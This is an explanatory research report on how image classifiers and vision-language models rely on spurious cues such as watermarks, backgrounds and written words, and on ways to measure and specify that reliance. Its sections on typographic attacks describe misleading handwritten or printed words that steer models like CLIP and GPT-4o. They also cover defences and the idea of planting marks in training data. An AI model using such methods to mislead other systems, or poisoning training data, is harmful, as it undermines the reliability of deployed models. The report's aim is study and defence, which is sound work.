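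These results are good evidence that the networks used the marked regions. Averaged over all classes, noise in spurious regions reduced the accuracy of four standard networks about as much as noise in core regions did. But Neuhaus and colleagues point out that this does not show whether a spurious feature could produce the label without the object. They also found that the top five neurons for "hummingbird" responded to similar pictures, and none picked out the bird feeder.

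### Showing the attribute without the object

A picture of a bird feeder with no hummingbird tests the feeder's effect on the classifier without noise or masks. It is hard to know which attributes to look for, but Neuhaus and colleagues developed a way to find candidates.

One method is to multiply each number in a picture's embedding by its weight for the class, then use principal component analysis to find the combinations of these products, called directions, that vary most within the class. The class score equals a constant plus one contribution from each direction. One direction for "hummingbird" corresponded to the feeder, which appears in only some of the training pictures.

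To see what a direction represented, the researchers started with a plain grey picture and altered it to increase that direction's contribution. If the resulting picture showed a feeder but no bird, and the network confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone was probably enough to produce that prediction. For each class, a person inspected the ten directions whose generated pictures received the most confident predictions. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained across 233 classes.

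For the test set, Spurious ImageNet, the researchers chose 100 of these features and collected 75 real photographs of each. Two people had to agree that a photograph contained the feature but not the class's object, and at least two of four classifiers had to assign it to the class anyway. Some photographs showed an object from another ImageNet class. For instance, classifiers labeled pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

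This test uses the area under the curve (AUC) as its metric. For hummingbirds, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hummingbird picture gets a higher hummingbird score than a randomly chosen picture of the spurious feature alone. An AUC of 1 is ideal, and 0.5 means the classifier separates the two groups no better than chance. The table gives the average AUC over the 100 classes for some of the models.

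| Classifier | Pre-training beyond standard ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | none | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | none | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | none | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | none | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-L CLIP | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 |

An AUC of 0.630 means that the wrong picture scores higher in about 37% of pairs, compared with about 8% at 0.917. Accuracy is a poor predictor of AUC. Without extra pre-training, ConvNeXt-L is more accurate than ViT-B but has a lower AUC. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, raised the AUC of both. One likely reason is that ImageNet-21k has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network has to learn to tell a feeder from a hummingbird. But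 flagpoles (with US flags as the spurious feature) and bookshops (with storefronts) remained difficult after this training.

The scores are not error rates for typical feeders, because the researchers again chose photographs that fooled classifiers. The ResNet50 in the first row also helped to select the pictures, which puts it at a disadvantage. However, a different adversarially trained ResNet50, the one that Singla and Feizi used, scored only 0.651. A classifier can also make errors despite a high AUC. If every feeder gets a hummingbird probability of 0.6 and every real hummingbird gets 0.9, the AUC is 1, yet the classifier labels every feeder a hummingbird.

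All of these classifiers date from 2023 or earlier. Some of the same researchers later applied the test to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) asked three such models whether they could see a particular object in pictures that did not contain it. They tested 380 kinds of object, using a collection of billions of web pictures.

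For each object, the researchers first had a language model write 50 descriptions of scenes that might cause a false "yes". One version of the method looked for web pictures that matched the descriptions. The other generated pictures and adjusted them until the vision-language model answered "yes" while a separate object detector found no such object. It then looked for real photographs that resembled the generated ones. In both versions, the researchers checked whether similar photographs caused the same mistake, to separate systematic errors from isolated ones.

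They found more than 19,000 clusters of misleading pictures, over 950,000 pictures in total. Some of the associations are easy to understand. Water cannons led to false reports of fireboats, and mountainsides led to false reports of ptarmigans, which live there. Others are stranger, such as pictures of beads that led one model to report leopards, possibly because some beads have a leopard pattern. The adjusted pictures were better at finding such strange associations because people and language models are unlikely to think of them in advance.

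The misleading pictures also worked on seven other models, including the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, then one of the best open models, so training on captions and general text had not removed the problem. As with Spurious ImageNet, the results do not give an error rate for ordinary use. The method also depends on the object detector to confirm that the object is absent. Augustin and colleagues discarded a picture if the detector found even a slight sign of the object, which makes mistakes less likely but throws away valid cases.

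### Sorting a class by the attribute

A large dataset usually contains some pictures of an object without the attribute that normally appears with it, such as an otter on dry land. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) used such pictures in *Spuriosity Rankings* to measure reliance on spurious attributes without editing any images. They sorted the pictures in each class by how strongly those attributes appeared and compared accuracy at the two ends of the ranking.

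To find the attributes, they extended Singla and Feizi's annotation to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Of 5,000 pairs of class and neuron, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes. A picture's spuriosity is the average, over the spurious neurons for its class, of

(neuron's value − class mean) / class standard deviation

A picture that is two standard deviations above the mean on one spurious neuron and exactly average on another has a spuriosity of 1. The researchers then tested 89 models on the ten pictures with the highest spuriosity and the ten with the lowest in each class's validation set.

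Every model did 10 to 30 percentage points worse on the pictures without the spurious attributes. The variance of this gap was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. Models also tended to have large gaps for the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between two models' gaps. Wang and colleagues conclude that reliance on spurious attributes depends more on the training data than on the training method, which fits the fact that nearly all of the models were trained on the same pictures.

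Adversarially trained networks were the exceptions among the models, doing worse on the low-spuriosity pictures than their accuracy on the high-spuriosity ones would predict. They also had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity and the lowest AUC in the table above, so three different tests gave consistent results for them.

The results for CLIP are less clear. It did better than predicted on the low-spuriosity pictures, but its relative foreground sensitivity was low in the noise test. For the noise test, Moayeri and colleagues fitted a head to RIVAL10's labelled pictures, whereas the CLIP models that did well in the sorting test chose a class by comparing the picture with captions, without training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP's encoder may carry plenty of information about backgrounds that only a head trained on ImageNet pictures learns to use.

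In 15.7% of the classes, models instead did worse when the spurious attribute was present. The most striking case is "car wheel", where the spurious attribute is the metallic body of a car. Models were on average 54.2 percentage points less accurate on pictures that strongly showed it. A car body usually accompanies a wheel, but it is better evidence for one of ImageNet's several classes of car. Such conflicts can easily arise because 63.8% of the spurious features that Wang and colleagues found were core features of some other class.

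Many of these errors are debatable. When a picture labelled "car wheel" shows a whole car, "convertible" is arguably a reasonable answer. Wang and colleagues checked a revised set of labels that records every class visible in a picture. In the five classes with the most strongly reversed gaps, 80% of the high-spuriosity pictures contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-spuriosity ones. The reversed gap for car wheels therefore reflects ambiguous labels as well as reliance on the car body.

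Ordinary gaps in accuracy can also be misleading, because pictures at the two ends of a ranking differ in more than one attribute. Otters on land may be in unusual poses or partly hidden by grass, and either could lower accuracy even if the classifier did not use water. Sorting pictures is therefore less conclusive than changing one attribute in the same picture, but it uses real photographs and is easy to apply to hundreds of classes.

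The same idea works for newer models. Hosseini and colleagues, whose fire hydrant results appear above, had a language model suggest up to 32 cues for each kind of object. An object detector then ranked the pictures by how clearly each cue appeared. In 93% of the sampled COCO pictures and 90% of the ImageNet ones, people agreed with the detector about whether the cue was present. The researchers asked several multimodal models yes-or-no questions about the object. When the object was absent, GPT-4o-mini reported it 26 times as often with the cue as without it.

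With so many candidate cues, some gap would appear by chance even if no cue mattered, but a comparison with random rankings indicated that the observed gaps were larger than chance would produce. The researchers found significant gaps in every model they tested, including Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model from 2026. They warn against using the figures to rank models, because the method searches for a strong cue in each model but may miss the strongest.

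### Cues that outlast their own location

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. As worded, the claim would seem to be a serious problem for every test that removes something from a picture.

They worked mainly with two artificial datasets. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and UrbanCars shows cars and another object pasted onto city or country backgrounds. Because these pictures are composites, the researchers could replace the background or delete the extra object without changing the bird or car or leaving a grey patch. They kept only the pairs in which this edit lowered the score of the predicted class by at least 0.5, so removing the cue changed the output in every pair they studied.

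Their question was how long the cue's influence stays in one place inside the network. They ran the classifier on both versions of a picture and paused at a chosen layer. In the run with the cue, they replaced the numbers at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run, then let the network finish. The share of the cue's effect that this undoes is

(original score − score after replacement) / (original score − cue-free score)

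If the original score is 8 and the cue-free score is 5, a score of 5.3 after the swap means the swap undid 90% of the effect, while a score of 7.7 means it undid only 10%.

The replacement undid most of the effect early in the network but little of it later. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and the network, the share of the effect undone fell to 20% or less and stayed there for at least three of the layers tested. This typically began 57% to 66% of the way through the network, when the information had already spread to other locations.

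The design of the networks explains some of this. A standard vision transformer takes its label from a separate summary vector, which Wang and Lu left unchanged. Once that vector contains the evidence, replacing patches cannot have any effect. The result for ResNet-50, which has no such vector, is more surprising. The background often fills most of a Waterbirds picture, so its remaining influence must largely have moved to the positions the bird occupies.

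The Waterbirds edit replaced land backgrounds with water and water backgrounds with land. The resulting change in score overstates the effect of removing the background, because it combines the loss of one cue with the addition of evidence for the other class.

Information about a cue can spread to other positions in later layers, so tests that remove only the cue's location there can miss most of its influence. Tests that edit the picture before it enters the classifier avoid this problem because they keep the cue out of the network. The spread also makes late-layer heat maps harder to interpret, because a highlighted position over the bird may contain information about the water. Some audits erase an attribute from the whole embedding, which does not depend on location.

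Hosseini and colleagues dropped the parts of multimodal models' visual input that corresponded to an object, and found that the models often still reported seeing it. They took this as a sign that the surroundings were enough to produce the answer. But if they dropped those parts after the encoder had processed the whole picture, as is usual for such models, the remaining parts could still have carried information about the object. Painting the object out of the photograph before encoding it would distinguish between the two explanations.

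## How does text in a picture become evidence for a class?

Text is easy for a network to extract. Lettering usually contrasts sharply with its background, so its edges stay clear even when the object is blurred or half hidden. A photographer's stamp looks almost the same in every picture, while horses differ in colour, pose and distance from the camera. Text can also be a good guide to the class, because people rarely add it at random. A stamp shows where a picture came from and the name on a van shows who owns it, so the same lettering often appears with whatever that photographer photographs or that firm drives.

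Classifiers come to depend on text in two ways. Some respond to the presence of a mark, regardless of its wording, because such marks appeared with one class in the training pictures. Others have learned to recognise written words, so a word in a picture can make them more likely to predict the class it names.

### The photographer's tag on horse pictures

PASCAL VOC is a collection of photographs in 20 classes, used for years in a standard contest for recognition software. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers gathered the 9,963 pictures in the 2007 edition automatically from Flickr, and neither they nor the contestants noticed for many years that horse pictures often carried a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures have one, usually along the bottom edge or in the bottom left corner.

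Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, found the tag while comparing two classifiers. One used Fisher vectors, an older method that describes small patches of a picture by how they differ from typical patches and passes the totals to a linear classifier. The other was a deep network first trained on ImageNet. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 80.45% and 81.60%. Average precision is high when the horse pictures come near the top of a list sorted by horse score. The tag was about as common in the test pictures as in the training pictures, so a classifier could move a fifth of the horses up the list by finding tags, and its test result would show no sign of a problem.

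To see where the horse score came from, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the class score and passes it back through the classifier one step at a time. Each input to a unit receives

(the input's contribution / all contributions to the unit) × the unit's share of the score

If a unit holds 6 points of the score and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The shares that reach the pixels form a heat map. Almost all of the horse score ended up in the corner with the tag for the Fisher vector classifier, and on the horse for the deep network.

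A heat map is weak evidence by itself, but this one suggested testing the classifier by removing or adding the tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, report that the Fisher vector classifier no longer found a horse in a horse picture after they removed the tag. The same edit barely changed the deep network's answer. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier reported a horse, which it had not done without the tag. These are single examples, not error rates, and the meadow may have contributed to the horse label. But the two car pictures differ only in the tag, so the tag can determine the label.

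Inspecting heat maps one by one takes too long for a whole collection, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically. They computed a heat map for every horse picture, shrank the maps to a common size and clustered similar ones. For the Fisher vector classifier, this produced four groups: one based on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, which sits in a different place in upright and wide pictures. The same procedure revealed that the deep network was using the artificial borders that pad a picture to a square as evidence for aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed by eye. The borders for this class were mostly plain blue.

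Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest why only one of the classifiers used the tag. The Fisher vector method divides the picture into areas and computes separate numbers for each, so if a tag always appears in the same area, some of those numbers depend almost entirely on it. The deep network had already learned about zebras and sorrel horses from ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection of pictures. In the 2015 comparison it was also fine-tuned on a later edition of PASCAL VOC, so the two classifiers did not learn from exactly the same photographs.

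However, depth alone does not stop a network from relying on text in a picture. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a deep network to pick out PASCAL's horses as anomalies among ImageNet pictures. Some of its heat maps highlighted the watermark, and others the bars and fences around the horses.

### The watermark that indicates a carton

In ImageNet, many training pictures of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that the watermark names a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, and a standard ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of validation pictures overall.

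To measure this reliance, the researchers placed a transparent watermark over the centre of every validation picture. The watermark was the Chinese word for "shortcut", written three times. They called the resulting dataset ImageNet-W and tested networks of several designs on it, including some trained on billions of web pictures. The table shows selected results, with changes in percentage points.

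| Model | Main training data | ImageNet accuracy | Change with watermark, all classes | Change with watermark, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | ImageNet | 78.5% | −14.8 | +22 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-H/14, MAE | ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| ViT-H/14, SWAG | 3.6 billion Instagram pictures | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |
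| ViT-L/14, CLIP | OpenAI's web pictures | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| ViT-H/14, CLIP | LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

Accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average. ResNet-50 did worst, dropping from 76.1% to 49.4%. CutMix, which pastes pieces of training pictures into one another, made the drop smaller, but much of it remained.

A watermark across the middle also covers part of the object, so the fall in overall accuracy doesn't measure the shortcut alone. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose about a hundredfold, from 0.07% on the original pictures to about 7.6% on the marked ones, but that is still low enough to suggest that many of the newly misclassified pictures went to other classes. For the smaller CLIP model in the table, the average probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01 points, so almost none of its lost accuracy can come from misclassifying pictures as cartons.

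The last column is better evidence, because covering a carton with characters should make it harder to recognise, yet every model recognised more cartons with the watermark than without it. The class has only about 50 validation pictures, so CLIP's gain of 12 points amounts to six pictures and ResNet-50's gain of 40 points to twenty. CLIP improved even though it never trained on ImageNet's labels. Carton pictures in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, carry similar watermarks, as Li and colleagues point out, so collecting more pictures from the web does not remove the correlation.

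Their watermark read "shortcut" instead of the name of a factory, and it still affected the models' predictions. They conclude that the models respond to the presence of a watermark, not its content. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

Watermarks also influence how some ImageNet pictures other than cartons are classified. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) removed a picture's 196 patches from a transformer's input one at a time and recorded how much the confidence in the correct class fell. Removing a patch entirely avoids leaving a grey square that could itself affect the prediction. In several pictures, the most influential patches covered a watermark, although the researchers don't say how common this is.

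They also divided the largest effect outside the object's bounding box by the largest effect inside it. On pictures that all three of their networks classified correctly, this ratio averaged 0.64 for a network trained on labels and 0.35 for DINO, a network of the same design first trained without labels. The training method can therefore change how much a network uses the surroundings. But the ratio covers everything outside the box, not just text, and text on the object, such as a name on the side of a truck, counts as part of the object.

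### Graffiti and freight cars

Lettering on a vehicle is harder to isolate than a tag in the corner of an image. The closest measurement comes from Neuhaus and colleagues, who searched for spurious features and found that graffiti is one for the class "freight car". Railway wagons often carry graffiti, but it also appears on walls and bridges.

The researchers sorted the nine million photographs of OpenImages, a public collection, by how strongly each one activated the graffiti direction. They then checked the 625 highest-ranked photographs that their adversarially trained network labelled "freight car". Of these, 179 contained no freight car and got the same wrong label from three other networks. The same search for hummingbirds found 77 such pictures. Neither count shows how often classifiers make these mistakes.

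Singla and Feizi's search had found no spurious feature for freight cars, even though graffiti also misleads the network they used. Graffiti evidently did not stand out in any of the five neurons they inspected for that class.

These classifiers may be responding to something other than letters. A wall with graffiti is also a large, flat, brightly coloured surface, much like the side of a freight car. Graffiti also looks quite different from a removal firm's name, so the result makes it more plausible that company lettering counts as evidence for "truck" but does not establish it. A direct test would show the classifiers the same van with its lettering, without it, and with equally bright shapes that form no letters.

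### Words that a model can read

Captions on the web often repeat words that are visible in the picture, so CLIP's training, which matches pictures with captions, rewards reading. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) reported that some of CLIP's neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to writing about it. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". When the researchers stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP misclassified the apple as an iPod. This became known as a typographic attack.

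*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, with 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" next to a clock. In a second version of the photographs, the researchers painted over the word in the colour of the note. The model has to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. The two versions come close to the ideal experiment for measuring reliance on text, because only the text differs.

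| Model | Correct with blank note | Correct with misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Guessing between the two options would be right half the time, but this CLIP model chose the written word in about two thirds of the pictures. Across 99 models that compare pictures with captions, accuracy fell by 26 points on average. Larger notes lowered accuracy more, which fits the earlier finding that networks rely more on a shortcut when it covers more pixels.

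The size of these 99 models made no clear difference, but their training data did. Models with the same architecture, ViT-B/16, scored from 68% to 92% on the misleading notes, depending on their training data. In models that answer questions, the language model matters too. Both LLaVA models in the table use the vulnerable CLIP encoder from the first row, but the one with the larger language model did far better, presumably because it makes better use of the visual evidence still in the embedding. But size doesn't guarantee a good score, since a 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored only 71%.

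GPT-4o's small loss on *SCAM* doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved, because *SCAM* tests recognition of clearly visible objects, which leave little room for doubt. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) found that added words substantially mislead several models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, when they judge whether a picture is real or fake. The visual evidence for that judgment is often faint, so text can change the answer more easily.

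### Presence or meaning

The carton watermark kept its effect when its wording changed. When a model reads the text, however, the wording should determine the effect. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested this in *QuISE* on 600 pictures with misleading text. Two vision-language models answered 88.9% of the questions correctly before the text was added and 57.1% afterwards. Changing how the text looked, such as by blurring, rotating or shrinking it, raised accuracy to 64.6%, while changing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%.

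The second figure is an average over several kinds of edit. Some replaced the word with a vaguer one or with meaningless characters, while others deleted the text, which removes its appearance as well as its meaning. Still, if the mere presence of lettering had caused the errors, a blurred or rotated word should have caused about as many as a harmless one.

A similar substitution could show which problem a classifier has. If a classifier labels the bakery's car "truck" because of its lettering, a tester can replace the bakery's name with nonsense letters of the same size and colour. If the label stays "truck", the classifier has probably learned to associate lettering with trucks. If the label changes with the words, so that "ship" on the door produces the label "ship", the classifier is responding to the words themselves. A classifier head trained on CLIP's encoder with pictures of trucks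 and cars might have both problems.

The remedies differ accordingly. A developer can weaken a learned correlation by changing the training pictures, for example by cropping out the horse tag or adding watermarks to every class at random. This removes nothing useful, because a copyright notice has nothing to do with whether a picture shows a horse. Balancing the classes this way doesn't stop a model from reading text, which for most purposes is a useful ability, since road signs, medicine labels and charts all require it. For a model that reads, the aim is to keep a written word from determining the answer when the question is about the object.

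### Defences against misleading words

Several defences for CLIP intervene in its attention heads, the units in each transformer layer that move information between patches. These are different from the head that turns an embedding into class scores. *Dyslexify* (2025) found that information about text appears abruptly in the second half of CLIP's layers, where certain attention heads add it to the summary vector. The defence tests heads one at a time on labelled pictures to find the ones responsible, then switches them off.

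Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, look for the same heads without labels. They first break each head's output into many separate features and collect the pictures that activate each feature. If the pictures resemble one another, for instance if all show Siamese cats, the feature probably represents an object. If they share only similar lettering, it probably represents text. A second score measures how strongly the feature depends on the patches containing text that has been added to a picture. The two measures largely agree in the last fifth of the layers, and the researchers tested each separately for choosing the text heads. The defence stops the summary vector from drawing on the picture's patches in the chosen heads.

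They compared the defences on five CLIP models. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with misleading labels, the models averaged 55.1% accuracy without a defence. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that learns a special word to put before each class name, raised this to 63.6%. *Dyslexify* reached 66.1%, or 68.5% in its own tests with more data. The new method reached 69.9% when it chose heads by the similarity of their pictures and 70.8% when it used the second score. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.0 and 0.4 points respectively. With the second score, muting a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced this loss from 0.4 to 0.3 points, but lowered accuracy on RTA-100 from 70.8% to 69.4%.

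Those losses are in object recognition. Muting the heads that carry text presumably makes the model worse at reading too, which an accuracy test on ImageNet classes would hardly detect. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial systems don't have.

Lu and colleagues' defence works outside the model. It finds text that might affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with a different irrelevant word in each. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, the defence uses that answer; otherwise, it keeps the answer for the original picture. This fallback protects questions that depend on reading, since replacing the number on a speed-limit sign with two unrelated words should not produce matching, sensible answers.

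On four models, including GPT-4.1-mini, the defence corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by misleading text, but it introduced errors in 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been right despite the text. Each protected question also takes several calls to the model instead of one.

### Who can place a mark

Both kinds of reliance create a security problem, because someone can trigger the shortcut without access to the classifier. They only need to put text on an object that a camera will see. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) treats printed words as a physical risk for household robots, which may use a model like CLIP to decide what to pick up. A system that screens pictures for signs of AI generation has the same problem, since whoever supplies the picture also controls any words in it.

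The horse photographer and the carton factories presumably marked their pictures to protect them or advertise their business, but the marks became evidence for a class. Someone could also plant such a correlation in a training set on purpose, by contributing marked pictures to a public website. The mark needn't appear on most pictures of the class, since a tag on a fifth of PASCAL's horse pictures was enough for a classifier to learn it.

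A developer can search the training pictures for marks concentrated in one class, but that search won't find a misleading word that someone writes on an object later. A test set from the same source may miss both problems. Classifiers that rely on the correlated mark score well on such a set, as they did with the horse tag in PASCAL, and the set contains few deliberately misleading words.

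## How can a written specification test whether "truck" rests on wheels rather than ears?

Software engineers often write down a property that a program must have and then check it automatically. This is hard for an image classifier because its input is pixels, and nobody can define a wheel in pixels. Mangal and colleagues wrote their specifications in named attributes and used CLIP to measure how strongly each attribute appears in a classifier's embedding. An auditor can then require wheels to appear more strongly than ears whenever the classifier predicts "truck", check the rule on test pictures, and in some cases prove that it holds.

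### The language

Their language, Con_spec, has two basic statements. The first, predict(truck), is true of a picture when the classifier labels it "truck". The second is the strength predicate, such as wheels > ears, which is true when the picture's strength for wheels exceeds its strength for ears. "Not", "and" and "or" combine these into longer statements, and the rule above becomes

predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears

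A picture breaks this rule only if the classifier labels it "truck" and wheels are no stronger than ears, so a picture labelled "cat" can't break it.

In Con_spec, a picture "has" wheels if wheels are stronger than every other attribute on a list, because Con_spec has no basic statement that an attribute is present. In practice, the list contains only attributes that don't belong in the picture. With this definition, rules can also go from attributes to classes. For example, a picture that has the attributes "metallic" and "wheels" but not "ears" should get the label "truck" or "car".

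None of these statements is true or false until someone chooses how to measure strength. The same classifier can satisfy a rule under one measure and break it under another.

### Measuring strength with CLIP

Mangal and colleagues put each attribute's name into about 70 caption templates, which gives captions such as "a photo containing a metallic object". CLIP turns each caption into a vector, and the average of these vectors is the attribute's direction. Nobody has to label any pictures for this. The strength of an attribute is the cosine similarity between its direction q and the picture's embedding e:

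cos(e, q) = (e · q) / (|e| |q|)

This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

The classifier under audit, ResNet18, has an embedding space of its own, so its embeddings can't be compared with CLIP's captions directly. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a simple map can translate between such spaces surprisingly well:

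e = Mz + d

Here z is the classifier's embedding, M is a 512 × 512 table of numbers and d is a list of 512 numbers. Mangal and colleagues fitted M and d on RIVAL10's training pictures to bring the mapped embeddings as close as possible to CLIP's embeddings of the same pictures. On the test pictures, the map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings (R-squared = 0.786).

If the map always reproduced CLIP's embedding exactly, every predicate would be as true for ResNet18 as for CLIP, and the audit would reveal nothing specific to ResNet18. In one test picture, the map preserved ResNet18's mistake of classifying a plane as a ship. CLIP recognised the plane from the picture itself but chose "ship" when given ResNet18's mapped embedding.

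For one picture of a lettered truck, the similarities might be as follows (invented figures):

| Attribute | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| metallic | 0.27 |
| wheels | 0.26 |
| tail | 0.23 |
| text | 0.22 |
| ears | 0.19 |

Wheels > ears is true for this truck (0.26 against 0.19), but text > tail is false, even though the truck has lettering and no tail. A predicate is also true or false when neither attribute is visible, as in a close-up of a truck's door, because one of the two numbers is nearly always larger.

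### Seventy-two rules for trucks

The rules come from the table of common attributes near the start of this report, which lists six attributes for trucks. Mangal and colleagues treated these six as relevant and the other twelve as irrelevant. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 6 × 12 = 72 predicates that should hold for a truck, including wheels > ears and metallic > tail. Cars have three relevant attributes, which gives 3 × 15 = 45 predicates. The ten classes together have 522.

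This way of pairing produces no rule that compares wheels with text, the comparison that matters most for the bakery's car. Text is on the truck's relevant list, so text > ears counts as desirable. The rules also do little to separate trucks from cars, because all three of the car's relevant attributes are on the truck's list too, and wheels > ears is a rule for both classes.

A predicate's satisfaction probability for a class is the share of that class's test pictures for which the predicate is true. If wheels > ears held for 480 of 500 trucks, its satisfaction probability would be 0.96. Mangal and colleagues calculated these probabilities once with CLIP's own embeddings and once with ResNet18's mapped embeddings. Both times, the truck predicates had consistently high probabilities, except for those involving text. The car predicates also had high probabilities.

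The researchers used these results to validate the measure. They argue that with an ideal measure, sensible predicates would hold for every picture of the class, so consistently low probabilities indicate a poor one.

### Proving a rule for a whole region

A test set contains only some of the pictures a classifier will be given, so Mangal and colleagues also tried to prove rules for whole regions of the embedding space. They kept only predicates that held for more than 95% of the training pictures, so they presumably dropped most of the text predicates.

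The proof relies on the fact that a strength predicate is a linear condition. Both cosines in wheels > ears divide by the length of e, so that length cancels. With the attribute directions scaled to length 1, the predicate becomes

(q_wheels − q_ears) · (Mz + d) > 0

The left side is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in z, plus a constant. The head is also linear, so requiring the truck score to be at least as high as each of the other nine adds nine more linear conditions. The region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the 512 numbers.

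A solver then looks for a counterexample, an embedding inside the box that the head labels "truck" but for which wheels > ears is false. Every condition is linear, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. Checking each rule took a few seconds at most. If the solver finds no counterexample, the rule holds for every possible picture whose embedding lies in the box. A head with several non-linear layers would need a more powerful solver.

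A counterexample is harder to interpret, because it is an embedding of 512 numbers that may not correspond to any photograph. It can mean that the classifier is faulty, the rule is bad, or the box contains embeddings that no real picture produces.

Without a box, the rules would almost certainly fail. By Farkas' lemma, the head's nine conditions guarantee wheels > ears everywhere only if the predicate's 512 weights are a sum of the nine conditions' weights, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. Such sums make up only a tiny fraction of all possible lists of 512 weights, so an exact match is very unlikely.

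A box helps, but it also includes combinations of values that never occur. If embeddings had only two numbers, three trucks might lie at (1, 5), (3, 3) and (5, 1). The smallest box around them runs from 1 to 5 in each direction, so it includes the corner (1, 1). A rule requiring the two numbers to add up to more than 4 holds for all three trucks but fails at that corner. A box with 512 dimensions has 2⁵¹² corners, and the solver searches the whole box for the worst point.

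Mangal and colleagues tried three kinds of box for ResNet18. The first enclosed all pictures the classifier labelled "truck", and the second only those it labelled correctly. For the third, they grouped pictures by which neurons were active and drew a box around each group, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars. They also measured the largest violation in each box, which is the most by which the irrelevant attribute could outscore the relevant one.

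For trucks, rectangular > patterned had the smallest violation, and wheels > colored-eyes had a large one. The researchers infer that wheels > colored-eyes is less likely to hold when the classifier predicts "truck". But each violation is measured at the worst point in a box, so it is weak evidence of how often the rule fails, and both rules had already held for more than 95% of the training pictures.

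For both trucks and cars, violations were smaller in the second box than in the first. The researchers expected this because the second box covers correct predictions. But the second box also lies inside the first, so its worst violation couldn't have been larger anyway. Violations were smaller still in the boxes for groups of pictures, and the violated rules differed from box to box. Two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes satisfied every rule, but each contained only one picture.

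The researchers also tested CLIP as a classifier, using boxes centred on the average embedding of a class. The solver found a counterexample to every rule, even when the box extended only a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. The largest violation was about 0.3 in these boxes and about 6 in boxes that extended two standard deviations. The solver doesn't divide by the embedding's length, so longer embeddings can give larger violations, including ones above 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines.

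The boxes may also have been too small to contain most real pictures, even though they included unrealistic embeddings. If the 512 numbers varied independently and were normally distributed, hardly any real picture would fall within two standard deviations of the mean on all of them. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the rules hold only in small regions, and they attribute many of the violations to noise in the boxes.

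### Heat maps of all the predicates

Hu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Mangal's, used the same classifier, map and attributes to look for the causes of errors. They arranged the predicates in a grid with a row and a column for each of the 18 attributes, which gives 324 cells. Each cell's colour shows how often the row's attribute is stronger than the column's. These semantic heat maps are unrelated to the heat maps that highlight parts of a picture.

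The grid contains only 153 distinct comparisons, because wheels > ears and ears > wheels are opposites and the diagonal compares each attribute with itself. For a single picture, the grid amounts to a ranking of the 18 attributes.

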